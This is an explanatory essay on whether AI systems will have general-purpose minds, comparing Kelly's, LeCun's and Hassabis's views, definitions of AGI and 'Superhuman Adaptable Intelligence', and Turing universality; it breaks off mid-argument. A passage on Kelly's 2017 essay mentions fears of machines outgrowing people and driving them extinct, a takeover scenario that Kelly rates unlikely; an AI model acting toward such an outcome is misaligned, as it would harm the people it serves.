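# Whether AI will have general-purpose minds, given that human minds are not fully general

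## What "general-purpose mind" can mean

A general-purpose mind is one that can handle, or learn to handle, a very wide range of tasks. The human mind is the usual example, and several AI companies aim to build a machine with a mind at least as broad. The technology writer Kevin Kelly disputed this example in April 2017, writing, "Humans do not have general purpose minds, and neither will AIs."

Kelly's sentence claims that human minds are specialised because evolution fitted them to survival on this planet, and it predicts that AI minds will be specialised too. One can accept either claim and reject the other. Human minds might be narrow while engineers, who do not have to work by natural selection, build broader ones. Or human minds might be general in a way that no machine ever copies. Whether we can infer anything about AI from the limits of human minds is therefore a separate question,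 and answering it requires first deciding what "general" means.

### Narrow AI and the term AGI

For most of its history, AI research produced narrow systems, programs that each do one kind of task. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It searched through enormous numbers of possible moves and replies and picked the line that led to the best-scoring position. Every part of that procedure, from the list of legal moves to the scoring of positions, was about chess. The AI theorists Legg and Hutter (2007) wrote in *Universal Intelligence* that if someone changed the rules of the game, Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

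"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is the name for the opposite ambition. The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which warned of arms races between countries with self-replicating factories and advanced AI. Gubrud used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations".

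The term spread from a separate origin, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recounted in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011). Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". (Goertzel dates the book to 2005, IBM to 2007.) The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea. The editors rejected that term partly because its opposite is "weak AI", a poor description of a system as strong at chess as Deep Blue, and partly because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's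 the Finish Line?*, the new term became popular among computer scientists who were frustrated by what they saw as a narrowing of their field.

Goertzel had doubts about the word "general". He liked that it recalled the "g factor", which IQ tests are meant to measure. But he wrote that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, though some systems can be more general than others.

Most definitions of AGI compare the machine with people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a machine to have at least the range of mental skills of a well-educated adult, and to be at least as good at them. *Artificial general intelligence*, from the engineers' association IEEE, instead emphasizes the capacity to acquire new skills efficiently and to carry knowledge from one setting into another without retraining for each task. The two emphases can lead to different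 judgments, since a machine might know everything that a well-educated adult knows but be unable to learn anything more.

### How one model came to do many tasks

Language models revived the argument about generality. A language model is an AI that developers train to predict text, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It contains a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units whose connections vary in strength. In the first stage, pre-training, the network receives stretches of text, much of it from the internet, and predicts what comes next. When the prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the connection strengths, or weights, to make the right continuation more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised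 chips. In the next stage, post-training, developers reward the model for outputs such as answers that people prefer or correct mathematical solutions.

Predicting text turned into a way of doing many tasks, though it sounds like one narrow task. This works because people can write a great many tasks as unfinished text. Suppose someone types several English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English sentence. The most likely continuation is the French translation of that last sentence, so a good enough predictor will translate it. If the examples are questions and answers instead, the same model answers questions.

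Developers used to take a pre-trained model and retrain it for each job, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples specific to that job. OpenAI's GPT-2 suggested that one model could do several tasks without this retraining, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on a larger scale with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They tried it on more than two dozen sets of language tasks under three conditions: with a written instruction alone, with an instruction and one worked example, or with as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout.

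GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions on a trivia test from the instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score was as good as any from models that researchers had retrained for the test and that also had to answer from memory. GPT-3 could also use a new word in a sentence after a single definition, but it struggled with some reading comprehension tests and with judging whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues called the effect "in-context learning", but they left open whether the model learns a task on the spot or recognises one from its training, which matters for whether to call it general.

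Developers have since added to this recipe. Many current models process images and sound as well as text, and they work through intermediate steps before answering. Some run as "agents", which use a web browser or other software to pursue a goal over many steps.

### Five senses of "general"

In the most demanding sense, a mind is general if it does well at any task that anyone could specify. No mind could meet that standard, as a puzzle from Legg and Hutter helps to show. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. The correct answer could be 10 in one task and 58 in another, on exactly the same evidence, so no single answer passes both.

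*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) points out a further obstacle: an unrestricted set of tasks would include the halting problem, which is to determine, for any computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. No algorithm can do that for every program. Majumdar adds that if the set is narrowed until success at every task is possible, the choice of tasks supplies all the content of the definition and the word "general" adds nothing. Legg and Hutter do not require perfection. They measure a machine by its average performance over every environment that a computer program could describe, giving more weight to simple environments.

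Computational universality is a far weaker property, and a common one. A system has it if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would qualify, and so would a person with a pencil, a rulebook and endless paper. Kelly objects that no real computer has unlimited time or memory, and that in the real world a delay can be fatal. Universality also describes what a machine could run, which may be very different from what it can do today. A new laptop can run a chess program or a translator, but it can't play chess or translate until someone installs the software.

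People who talk about "general-purpose AI" mostly mean breadth. A system is broad if it can already do many kinds of task, as a chatbot does when it summarises a report, drafts a letter and writes code. How broad a system is depends on how one counts tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules, as a general-purpose system because researchers can adapt such models to several jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules bind to them. A reader from outside biology might well call these one job. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by using an existing list from the psychology of human abilities. It has ten entries, including mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and speed, and each counts for a tenth of the total score.

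A newborn baby would score close to nothing on any such list, but its mind may still be general in the learning sense of the word. In this sense, a mind is general if it can become competent at many kinds of task that it could not do before. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes an even broader definition, "the ability to learn anything". A system can be able to learn while having hardly any skill. Legg and Hutter describe a very simple program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. Deep Blue would easily beat this program at chess, but Legg and Hutter rate the program as more intelligent because it would pick up some regularity in almost any setting, where Deep Blue would pick up none.

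Psychologists use "general intelligence" in another sense, to mean a common factor called g. This is a single statistical quantity that accounts for the way scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. If the people in a large group who know the most words also tend to do best at arithmetic and at completing patterns of shapes, the group's scores have a common factor. It describes differences between people, so it does not measure anything that the whole group is unable to do, because a task that everybody fails produces no differences in scores. IQ scores are also relative, since the average is set at 100 however much or little the average person can do.

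### A chess player who never wins

A woman could learn chess at forty from a friend and a library book, play every week for twenty years, and never beat the free program on her phone. Would she have a general-purpose mind?

Whether a woman who always loses to a chess program has a general-purpose mind depends on what the term means. If it requires success at every task, she does not have one, because she fails at beating the program. The program does not have one either, since it can only play chess. If computational universality is enough, she qualifies, because she could work through the program's printed instructions by hand and play exactly the moves it would, although a single move might take longer than the rest of her life. In breadth, she is far ahead of the program, because she drives, cooks, does her own accounts and can tell when a friend is upset.

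If generality means the ability to learn, the comparison is less clear. She learned chess, and if her club changed the rules tomorrow, she would be playing the new game by evening, while the program would need a programmer to change it. Yet after twenty years of practice, she still plays worse than the program. Anyone who says that people can learn any task therefore has to specify how well and how fast. If generality means the common factor in mental test scores, her scores would show how she compares with other people, but not whether human minds in general are broad or narrow.

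Two of her friends could agree on every fact about her and still argue about her mind, because one is thinking of the games she lost and the other of everything else she does.

The same uncertainty applies to the strongest AI systems publicly available in December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both score highly in fields as different as physics reasoning, interactive 3D design and planning for robots, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues compared recent models on a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering. Hong gave both models and four others real tasks from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and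 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

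## Kelly and LeCun's view that no mind is general

Kevin Kelly and the computer scientist Yann LeCun both think that people mistake their own minds for general ones. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He was chief AI scientist at Meta's research lab and now chairs AMI Labs. Both men argue that evolution shaped human thinking for survival and that no mind can be good at everything. Kelly predicted that no single AI would outperform people at everything they do, while LeCun is certain that machines will one day match people in every domain.

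### Five assumptions and five replies

The question audiences most often asked Kelly about AI was whether machines would outgrow us, take our jobs and resources, and leave us extinct. He answered it in his 2017 essay for the online magazine Backchannel. He knew that serious people, including Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, feared this outcome. But he thought the fear depended on five assumptions that nobody had evidence for, and he countered them with five "heresies".

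| What believers in a takeover assume | What Kelly replies |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| Developers will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like ours | People do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not have them either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit how closely other materials can imitate human thinking |
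| Intelligence can grow without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are finite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Progress needs other things besides intelligence |

The case against general minds is in the first two rows, and the second depends on the first. The last three replies could all be true of an AI with a completely general mind. Kelly's example for the final row is medical research, where experiments on living cells take days, months or years to show results, however intelligent the researcher is.

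### From many kinds of thinking to no general mind

Kelly begins by rejecting the idea of intelligence as a single line that rises from simple minds to clever ones, which is how the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew it in his book *Superintelligence*. Such a line makes it easy to imagine a machine further along it than any person. Kelly compares it to the old idea of evolution as a ladder with humans on the top rung. He writes that there is no such ladder, because every species alive today, including bacteria, has gone through the same three billion years of successful reproduction.

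Kelly argues that if intelligence were one quantity, we could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by it, and we can't. Zoologists have separate measures for many different abilities. A squirrel, in his example, can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Machines' abilities are just as uneven. A calculator is excellent at arithmetic, and a search engine stores every word on billions of web pages, but people can do many things that neither can.

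Kelly therefore thinks of intelligence as a space. We can picture it by giving each kind of thinking, such as memory for places or deduction, its own axis. Each mind is then a point whose position records how strong it is on every axis. No location in this space deserves the name "general". Kelly puts the human mind "in the corner somewhere", though people imagine it at the centre with specialised minds around it. He places it there because it evolved over millions of years to keep one species alive on one planet.

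That picture alone does not show that the human mind is narrow. A mind in an unusual position in the space could still be broad. The geometry also allows a mind that is strong on every axis, which would give "smarter than humans" a clear meaning. Kelly rules out such a mind with an engineering maxim that a designer can't optimise everything: "You can only have tradeoffs." He allows that someone could build a mind like a Swiss Army knife, which would do many things passably and none very well, but it would lose to specialised minds at each job.

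He concludes from the maxim that artificial minds will exceed people in many dimensions, "but no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this to the industrial revolution. After 200 years, some machines can outrun people, others can lift more and others can cut more precisely, but no single machine can beat an average human at everything that person does.

The maxim, though, compares a generalist with specialists, while the prediction compares it with people. An AI could lose to a specialised machine in every field and still beat every person in all of them, just as a decathlete might come last in every Olympic final and still win every event at a school sports day. The trade-off supports Kelly's prediction only if people are already close to the best that any specialist could be. Elsewhere in the essay he asks what evidence we have that the limit of intelligence "is not us", but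 his own examples of the calculator and the search engine suggest that people are far from the limit in at least some fields.

The prediction also depends on what counts as one entity. Kelly accepts the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's idea that a human mind is a society of simpler minds, each with its own way of thinking. He expected engineers to combine artificial modes of thought into similar societies, some more complex than a human mind. If many specialised abilities in one skull make up one mind, then many specialised programs in one data centre might too. Kelly himself says that all the industrial machines together already beat people at running, lifting and cutting. They fail his test only because they are separate machines.

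Kelly ended by saying that he could be wrong. Someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence, or find that intelligence has no limits, and he put the chance of a runaway superhuman AI above zero. He compared it to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but should not govern policy on everything else. He thought it more likely that AI would produce hundreds of new species of thinking, most of them unlike ours and none of them general-purpose.

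### What Kelly has written since

Kelly still expects AIs to be numerous and specialised. But he is now less sure of the theory behind that forecast, and he gives today's large general systems much more credit than readers of his 2017 essay would expect.

In September 2025 Kelly published *The Periodic Table of Cognition* on his blog, The Technium. He wrote that people thought water was an element until they learned to control electricity and used it to split water into its parts. He thinks intelligence will likewise turn out to be a compound, made of dozens or hundreds of simpler abilities such as long-term memory, spatial awareness and planning. He asked ChatGPT to help him draw up a table of these elements, and it suggested 49, which he coloured according to how well engineers can reproduce each one. He predicted that different mixtures of them will produce thousands of types of mind.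 The table illustrates his idea but is not evidence for it, and Kelly expects every current theory of intelligence, including his own, to prove "profoundly wrong".

He gave the same picture in an interview with Every, an online publication, where he called humans "an edge species" that occupies one point among many possible minds. He also thought Minsky's society resembled a design called mixture of experts, which some language models use. Such a model contains many specialised parts and selects the ones that suit each input. But the example does not clearly support Kelly's view, since the specialised parts all belong to one model that handles many kinds of task.

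In early 2026, Kelly proposed three broad ingredients of a human-like intelligence in *Three Modes of Cognition*. The first is reasoning from knowledge, the book smarts of language models, at which he wrote that machines already greatly exceed people. The second is "world sense", a grasp of how things fall, bounce and flow, and that objects still exist when nobody can see them. The third is continuous learning. Kelly complained that chatbots do not retain a user's correction in the next conversation, and he considered this a major reason why AI agents had not replaced human workers.

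This argument differs from the one Kelly made in 2017. Engineers can work through a list of missing ingredients, and he did not say that any trade-off would stop one machine from having all three. He said it was unknown whether present neural networks could learn continuously. His case for specialised machines was now that many jobs don't need all three, since driving a car mostly takes world sense and answering questions mostly takes knowledge.

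Kelly returned to the trade-off in September 2026, in *Robot Basketball*. He had bet Craig Mod a round of gelato that no team of robots would beat the best professional basketball players by 2040. He thinks it is not that difficult to build a machine that excels at shooting, sprinting, jumping or dribbling, but hard to combine these skills in one body without making it much worse at each. Power makes it harder, because a person uses perhaps 400 watts playing basketball while a robot needs about 2,000 for strenuous movement. Kelly calls humans an "existence proof" that one body can combine these skills. But he expects any robot that succeeds at basketball to be designed for basketball, and to lose at volleyball. He thinks the wider lesson will be that a general humanoid robot is not very useful, and that people will build separate machines to restock shelves, clean and cook.

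A month earlier, in another post on The Technium, Kelly cast doubt on his own starting point by writing that we don't know whether intelligence has one dimension or many. In 2017 he had listed the claim that it has many as the first of his heresies, and as recently as September 2025 he had called it clear. If the number of dimensions is an open question, so is his picture of a space of minds with humans in one corner. In the same post, he still imagined people building minds for particular purposes, such as proving theorems, writing stories or managing the climate.

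In October 2026 Kelly published "Swarm Intelligence", a sketch of the world in fifty years' time. In its opening lines, relayed in RSS Parrot's *The Technium* (2026), he rejects the future he thinks most people expect, "one huge AI in the sky". He had already written about hive minds and systems that organise themselves from the bottom up in his 1994 book *Out of Control*. According to Toohey's *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994* (2026), he now regards language models as proof of that book's thesis.

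Later that October, in *Most Improbable Agent of You* (2026), Kelly described the leading AI models as generalists, trained on everything and aimed at everyone. He complained that they end up average, while he wants a personal AI as odd as its owner. He also preferred a billion AIs to three or four because that would spread power more widely. That reason for wanting many AIs would still apply if one machine could do everything.

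In his most recent statement, *New Units of Knowledge* (November 2026), he compares AI to a genie that does whatever its owner asks. He argues that people will still use other people's genies because their own will do some jobs more slowly, less well or at greater cost. He adds that no AI will ever be as smart as all AIs together. These claims are much weaker than his 2017 prediction. A genie that outdid every human at every task could still be less capable than all the genies combined, and its owner might still save money by hiring another.

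In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's new institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of AI agents that can do more together than any one model. They would call such a society AGI. Kelly takes the same arrangement as a sign that no single AI has a general mind, though both descriptions could fit the same system.

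### LeCun on the word "general"

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with Google's James Manyika in Daedalus, LeCun began with a concession that Kelly never made. "There is no question in my mind", he said, that machines will at some point be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. He objected to the term AGI. He argued that people who use it really mean human-level AI, and that the term hides an assumption that human intelligence is general, when it consists only of abilities that evolved because they helped us survive.

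LeCun said that if people had general intelligence, nobody could buy a $30 device that beats them at chess. He added that mathematicians could once make a career of filling in tables of logarithms, and that science fiction writers imagined testing a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve an integral with symbols. Computers now do both far better than people, because these tasks turned out not to be very hard to compute, though they are hard for humans. LeCun prefers the term "artificial super intelligence" because using it requires no assumption about what human minds are like.

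Whether the gadget proves LeCun's point depends on the meaning of "general", as it did in the case of the chess player who never beats the program on her phone. His argument works only if "general" means performing well wherever good performance is possible. Someone who takes it to mean able to learn a wide range of skills can accept everything he says about the gadget and still call people general.

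LeCun also told Manyika that no intelligence can ever be completely general. He relied on the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats another on average across all possible problems. His claim applies to every possible mind, including the machines he expects to match people in every area. The two views are consistent because, by his definition, matching people in every area would not make a machine general.

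### Circular definitions and blind spots

In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors set out the case at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They begin with two reasons people give for calling the human mind general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can already do many different things, such as plan, handle small objects, think abstractly and understand a scene. The second is that people can train for almost any speciality, such as medicine, plumbing or chess.

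The authors reply that both reasons are circular, because people judge generality by human activities and then find that humans do well. A list drawn from the lives of bats would include catching a moth in the dark by its echo, and humans would do badly on that list. The authors themselves give echolocation as an example of something animals can do and people can't.

They also appeal to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for computers, and the reverse. People can walk across a cluttered room without thinking, yet engineers have struggled for decades to make robots do it. People need years of study to play chess well, but a simple program can play it superbly. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution most refined the abilities our survival depended on, so those abilities feel effortless to us. If they are right, how hard a task feels is a poor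 guide to how hard it is, and our feeling that we can do anything is just as unreliable.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. They say he "is not objectively good at chess". He is good by human standards, but it is not very hard to write software that plays much better. The gap is similar in the board game Go. In September 2026, The Technium linked to a report that the strongest human player had beaten the strongest Go program, which was remarkable news even though the human started with a two-stone advantage.

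Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people adapt well within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for and poorly outside it. Chess is an awkward example for their case, because evolution didn't prepare people for it, yet children learn it in an afternoon and some adults become very good, though not as good as computers. The authors would answer that they claim only that people can't adapt to such tasks "at a high level". Their disagreement with those who call humans general then looks smaller, since both could agree that people can learn an enormous variety of things and that machines will beat them at many of these.

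Goldfeder and colleagues explain why humans feel more general than they are. They write that we cannot perceive our own blind spots and that, with limited memory, time and attention, we handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". Yet people have found the blind spots that the paper describes. We learned about echolocation by studying animals, about our weakness at chess by building computers, and about our errors in judging probabilities through psychology experiments. People evidently can detect some of their limits by comparing themselves with other things. For limits that nobody has detected, Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the argument that a brain can represent almost none of the vast number of possible functions.

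### Three requirements for a definition

If human minds are specialised, definitions of AGI that use them as the model of generality have a problem. Goldfeder and colleagues sort existing definitions by whether a machine must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: all tasks, all important ones, all those people can do, or all the important ones people can do.

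They then set three requirements. The goal must be feasible, at least in theory. The definition must be consistent, so that anything it calls "general" really is general. And researchers must be able to measure progress towards the goal. Legg and Hutter's measure fails on feasibility, they argue, because no machine with finite resources could perform strongly in every environment a computer could describe. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares a machine with a well-educated adult, fails on consistency because human thinking is not general. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". This description fails for the same reason, and it also leaves out physical tasks such as walking.

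OpenAI's definition covers highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It appears twice in the authors' table of failures. In one row they credit it to another paper and call it inconsistent because it covers only tasks of economic value. In the other they credit it to OpenAI and call it impossible to assess because the list of tasks to test would never stop growing. They do say that a definition can fail in more than one way.

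The requirement of consistency eliminates most of the definitions, and it depends on a very strict reading of "general". A hospital can be called general without treating every disease. The AI researcher François Chollet wrote that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but it is one only if "general" has to mean "without limits".

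The authors expect readers to object that this is all semantics. They answer that words matter a great deal when they name the goal of a field. Researchers who believe that humans are general, they argue, may set out to copy humans, which is far too small an ambition, and may misunderstand how to build what they want. This worry is reasonable, but Hendrycks and colleagues treat the educated adult only as a minimum, and their definition doesn't limit developers to that level.

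### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. They define it as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. Their abstract gives a looser definition, which covers only the important things that people do. The difference could matter, because the stricter definition would also include less important tasks, such as juggling and card games.

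The measure of SAI is how quickly a system acquires new skills and learns new tasks. The authors reject any checklist of abilities because the number of possible skills is unlimited and testers could never finish. They believe speed of learning avoids this problem because anyone can time it.

Timing a machine on one task is easy, but rating its overall adaptability requires a choice of tasks. Suppose one system learns chess in an hour and welding in a month, and another learns welding in an hour and chess in a month. Which is more adaptable depends on how much each skill counts. The authors would presumably weight tasks by usefulness, but they say they have not yet defined usefulness precisely and leave that to other work. They therefore still face the difficulty they found in OpenAI's definition. The definition of SAI also sets no time limit, so a machine that needed a thousand years to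 learn plumbing would satisfy it, though the machine would score badly on adaptability.

The paper also argues for specialised machines. It says that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry, because a machine with limited resources that has to do both will probably do each worse than a specialist. It makes an exception for a system that specialises internally, for example by sending each task to a separate module. This exception is large, because it allows one product to do both jobs well if it has suitable modules.

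To reach SAI, the authors favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns, without human labels, to predict one part of its data from another. Language models already learn this way from text. The authors would add world models, which predict the state of the world after a given action. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun explains that such a model lets a machine plan, because it can simulate a sequence of actions before carrying it out. The model should predict in an abstract form that leaves out unpredictable detail, much as the gas laws relate pressure to temperature without tracking each molecule.

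LeCun doubts that language models alone will reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments, which Goldfeder and colleagues repeat, is that a model's errors build up as it produces more text. If the chance of an error at each step is e, an answer of n steps has no errors with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of error per step, an answer of 100 steps is free of errors about 37% of the time, and an answer of 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never goes back to correct one. Many systems now produce several candidate answers, check them and keep the best. LeCun told Manyika that these are no longer pure language models and perform a primitive kind of search. The formula does not describe such systems, so it does not show that systems built around language models must fail at long tasks.

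### Whether SAI is AGI under another name

A machine that can learn every human task, and useful tasks beyond those, sounds much like a general intelligence. Two imaginary machines help show how close the resemblance is. One starts out knowing nothing but can learn any human job in a week and then do it better than the best person. The other starts with all the skills of a well-educated adult but never learns anything new.

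Only the fast learner qualifies as SAI. Hendrycks and colleagues test present abilities, so their definition of AGI would favour the finished adult and is clearly different from SAI. But IEEE's description of AGI emphasizes learning, and the fast learner is an excellent example of AGI by that standard. For anyone who already thinks of generality as the ability to learn, SAI is a new name for AGI with a higher standard.

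Goldfeder and colleagues come close to accepting this. They say their definition most resembles Chollet's, which measures how efficiently a system acquires skills. They list two differences. They object to calling such a system general, and they reject Chollet's view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence. They answer the charge of renaming by arguing that even a very adaptable machine can learn only a small part of all possible tasks, so the word "general" would be false. LeCun put it more simply in the conversation with Manyika, saying "it's the word general that I just don't agree with."

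The one substantive difference is that the authors require an SAI to be able to become better than people at each task, but not to be better at all of them at the same time. Similarly, a student may be able to qualify in any profession without having qualified in all of them.

How much this matters depends on whether the machine keeps its old skills while it learns new ones. If it does, it will eventually do everything that people do, and the distinction will disappear. If each new skill pushes out an old one, its owners could copy the machine and train each copy for one job. The result would be one general learner and many specialists, which is roughly what the authors recommend. They want developers to build the strongest specialists they can and to combine them where necessary. LeCun does not want every model to be narrow, however. He told Manyika that today's successful protein models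 are very specialised, and that there is hope for more generic scientific models that researchers could adapt to a particular experiment.

### Where Kelly and LeCun part

Kelly and LeCun agree almost completely about human minds. Both call them specialised products of evolution and point to calculating machines to show how much we lack. By 2026 they also agreed about what language models lacked. Kelly's world sense is close to LeCun's world models, and Kelly's complaint that chatbots never learn from correction concerns the ability SAI is supposed to measure.

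Kelly and LeCun disagree about how far human performance is from the best possible. LeCun thinks people are so far below it that a machine can be specialised, as every mind must be, and still match us in every domain. In 2017, Kelly expected the trade-offs to limit machines sooner, so that any machine ahead of us in some respects would stay behind in others. He has not withdrawn that prediction, though it is hard to reconcile with a genie that can do whatever its owner asks.

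They also differ over the idea of being smarter than a person, which Kelly called meaningless. LeCun uses it freely and compares working with future AI systems to leading a team of people smarter than oneself.

Kelly's basketball example could help decide between them. He predicts in *Robot Basketball* that a machine good enough to win at basketball will be unable to win at volleyball. An SAI with a suitable body would have to be able to learn both and beat the best human players at each.

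## The view that human minds are already general

In December 2025 LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS" on the podcast The Information Bottleneck. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*. Hassabis accepts that human minds have limits but considers them "extremely general".

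Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's standard of doing well in every environment a computer program could describe. Hassabis agreed that any practical system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he thinks a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that human brains and AI foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many uses, "are approximate Turing Machines". Goldfeder and colleagues attribute the same objection to Elon Musk. They deny confusing the two terms and say that humans have neither kind of intelligence.

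LeCun had said on the podcast that people are weak at chess because we lack the speed and memory to explore a huge tree of moves and replies. Hassabis answered that it is amazing people could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Chess is weak evidence for Hassabis's view, because people designed the game for people, and a game that nobody could learn would have died out. Science is better evidence, since nobody designed atoms or stars to be easy to understand. Knowing what the Sun is made of was no use to a hunter-gatherer, yet people with much the same brains found out. LeCun could reply that any list of human discoveries contains only what people were able to discover. That is true, but the list is surprisingly long for a mind that evolved to find food and avoid predators.

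### A rulebook, a pencil and endless paper

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing set out to describe exactly what a person does when calculating by rote. He imagined a machine with an endless tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine reads one square at a time and is in one of a fixed number of states, which work like places in a set of instructions. A finite list of rules determines what the machine writes, which way it moves, and which state it enters next, based on its current state and the symbol it reads.

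A person can do the machine's job. Suppose a man who has never heard of binary numbers receives a strip of paper with 1011 on it. His instructions tell him to start at the right-hand end. If he sees a 1, he must change it to 0 and move one square left. If he sees a 0 or a blank, he must change it to 1 and stop. He changes the last two 1s to 0s, changes the 0 before them to 1 and stops, which leaves 1100. In binary, 1011 is eleven and 1100 is twelve, so he has added one without knowing that he was adding. The same instructions would work for a number of any length.

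Those instructions do only one job. Turing found that a single rulebook can do every such job, because it can contain instructions for following any other rulebook written on the tape. A machine with such a rulebook is universal. Computer scientists generally accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a universal machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following definite steps. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "following definite steps" is an informal idea, but the many attempts to make it precise all cover the same calculations.

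David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, argues in Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, a podcast interview, that people are universal computers. He reasons that we can simulate a universal Turing machine by mental arithmetic, so we must have its power, and he says no model of computation is more powerful. Strictly speaking, a person is universal only with paper to write on, because a brain alone has a finite memory and some calculations are too long for it.

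### Universal but slow

LeCun conceded most of this in his reply on X. He accepted that a properly trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing complete, or universal. But he argued that such a person would be horribly inefficient at most computing problems, and that efficiency matters because every real mind has limited time and memory. A phone can carry out more than a billion simple steps in a second. A person doing one step a second without sleeping would need almost 32 years to do a billion.

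In a later paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues concede less. They call it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing complete, and they think their case against general minds would hold even if brains were.

Kelly had made a similar reply in 2017. He thought that people who hope to build human minds in silicon misunderstand the Church–Turing thesis. He argued that two computers made of very different materials are not equivalent when running time is taken into account, so only something very like wet human tissue can produce very human-like thought.

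Kelly is right about time, but his conclusion about wet tissue does not follow. A modern laptop can run 1980s console games at full speed, even though its chips are very different, because it is fast enough to imitate the console's chips. Whether silicon can keep up with a brain depends on speed and cost, so wet tissue would be necessary only if nothing else were fast enough.

Hassabis accepts that limits matter. He wrote that Magnus Carlsen may not play chess optimally, because Carlsen has finite memory and limited time to choose a move. So Hassabis and LeCun agree about most of the facts but define "general" differently. Hassabis uses it for what a mind could learn if it had enough resources, while LeCun uses it for what a mind can do with the resources it has.

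### Why universality is not enough

Even with unlimited time and memory, universality would not make a mind general, because very simple machines are universal too. In 1962 Marvin Minsky described a universal machine with seven states and four symbols, which needs at most 28 rules. Nobody would say that this machine has a general mind, since it can do nothing useful until someone supplies a program.

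Carrying out a calculation is also different from understanding it. Suppose a computer program with superhuman ability in physics discovers a theory that no person has thought of. Someone with enough paper and several million years could work through the program by hand and write down the theory. They might understand it no better than the man with the strip of paper understood addition. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 when he imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese. Some critics replied that the person and the rules together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the person only follows rules, which Minsky's machine could also do.

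Hassabis wrote about learning anything computable, which sounds like more than computing it. If a teacher can supply complete instructions, it isn't much more, since installing software would count as learning. If the learner has to work out a pattern from examples, no program can learn every computable pattern. Take any program p that always makes a prediction about the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. We can build a sequence that defeats it by running p at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction:

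xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁, …, xₙ)

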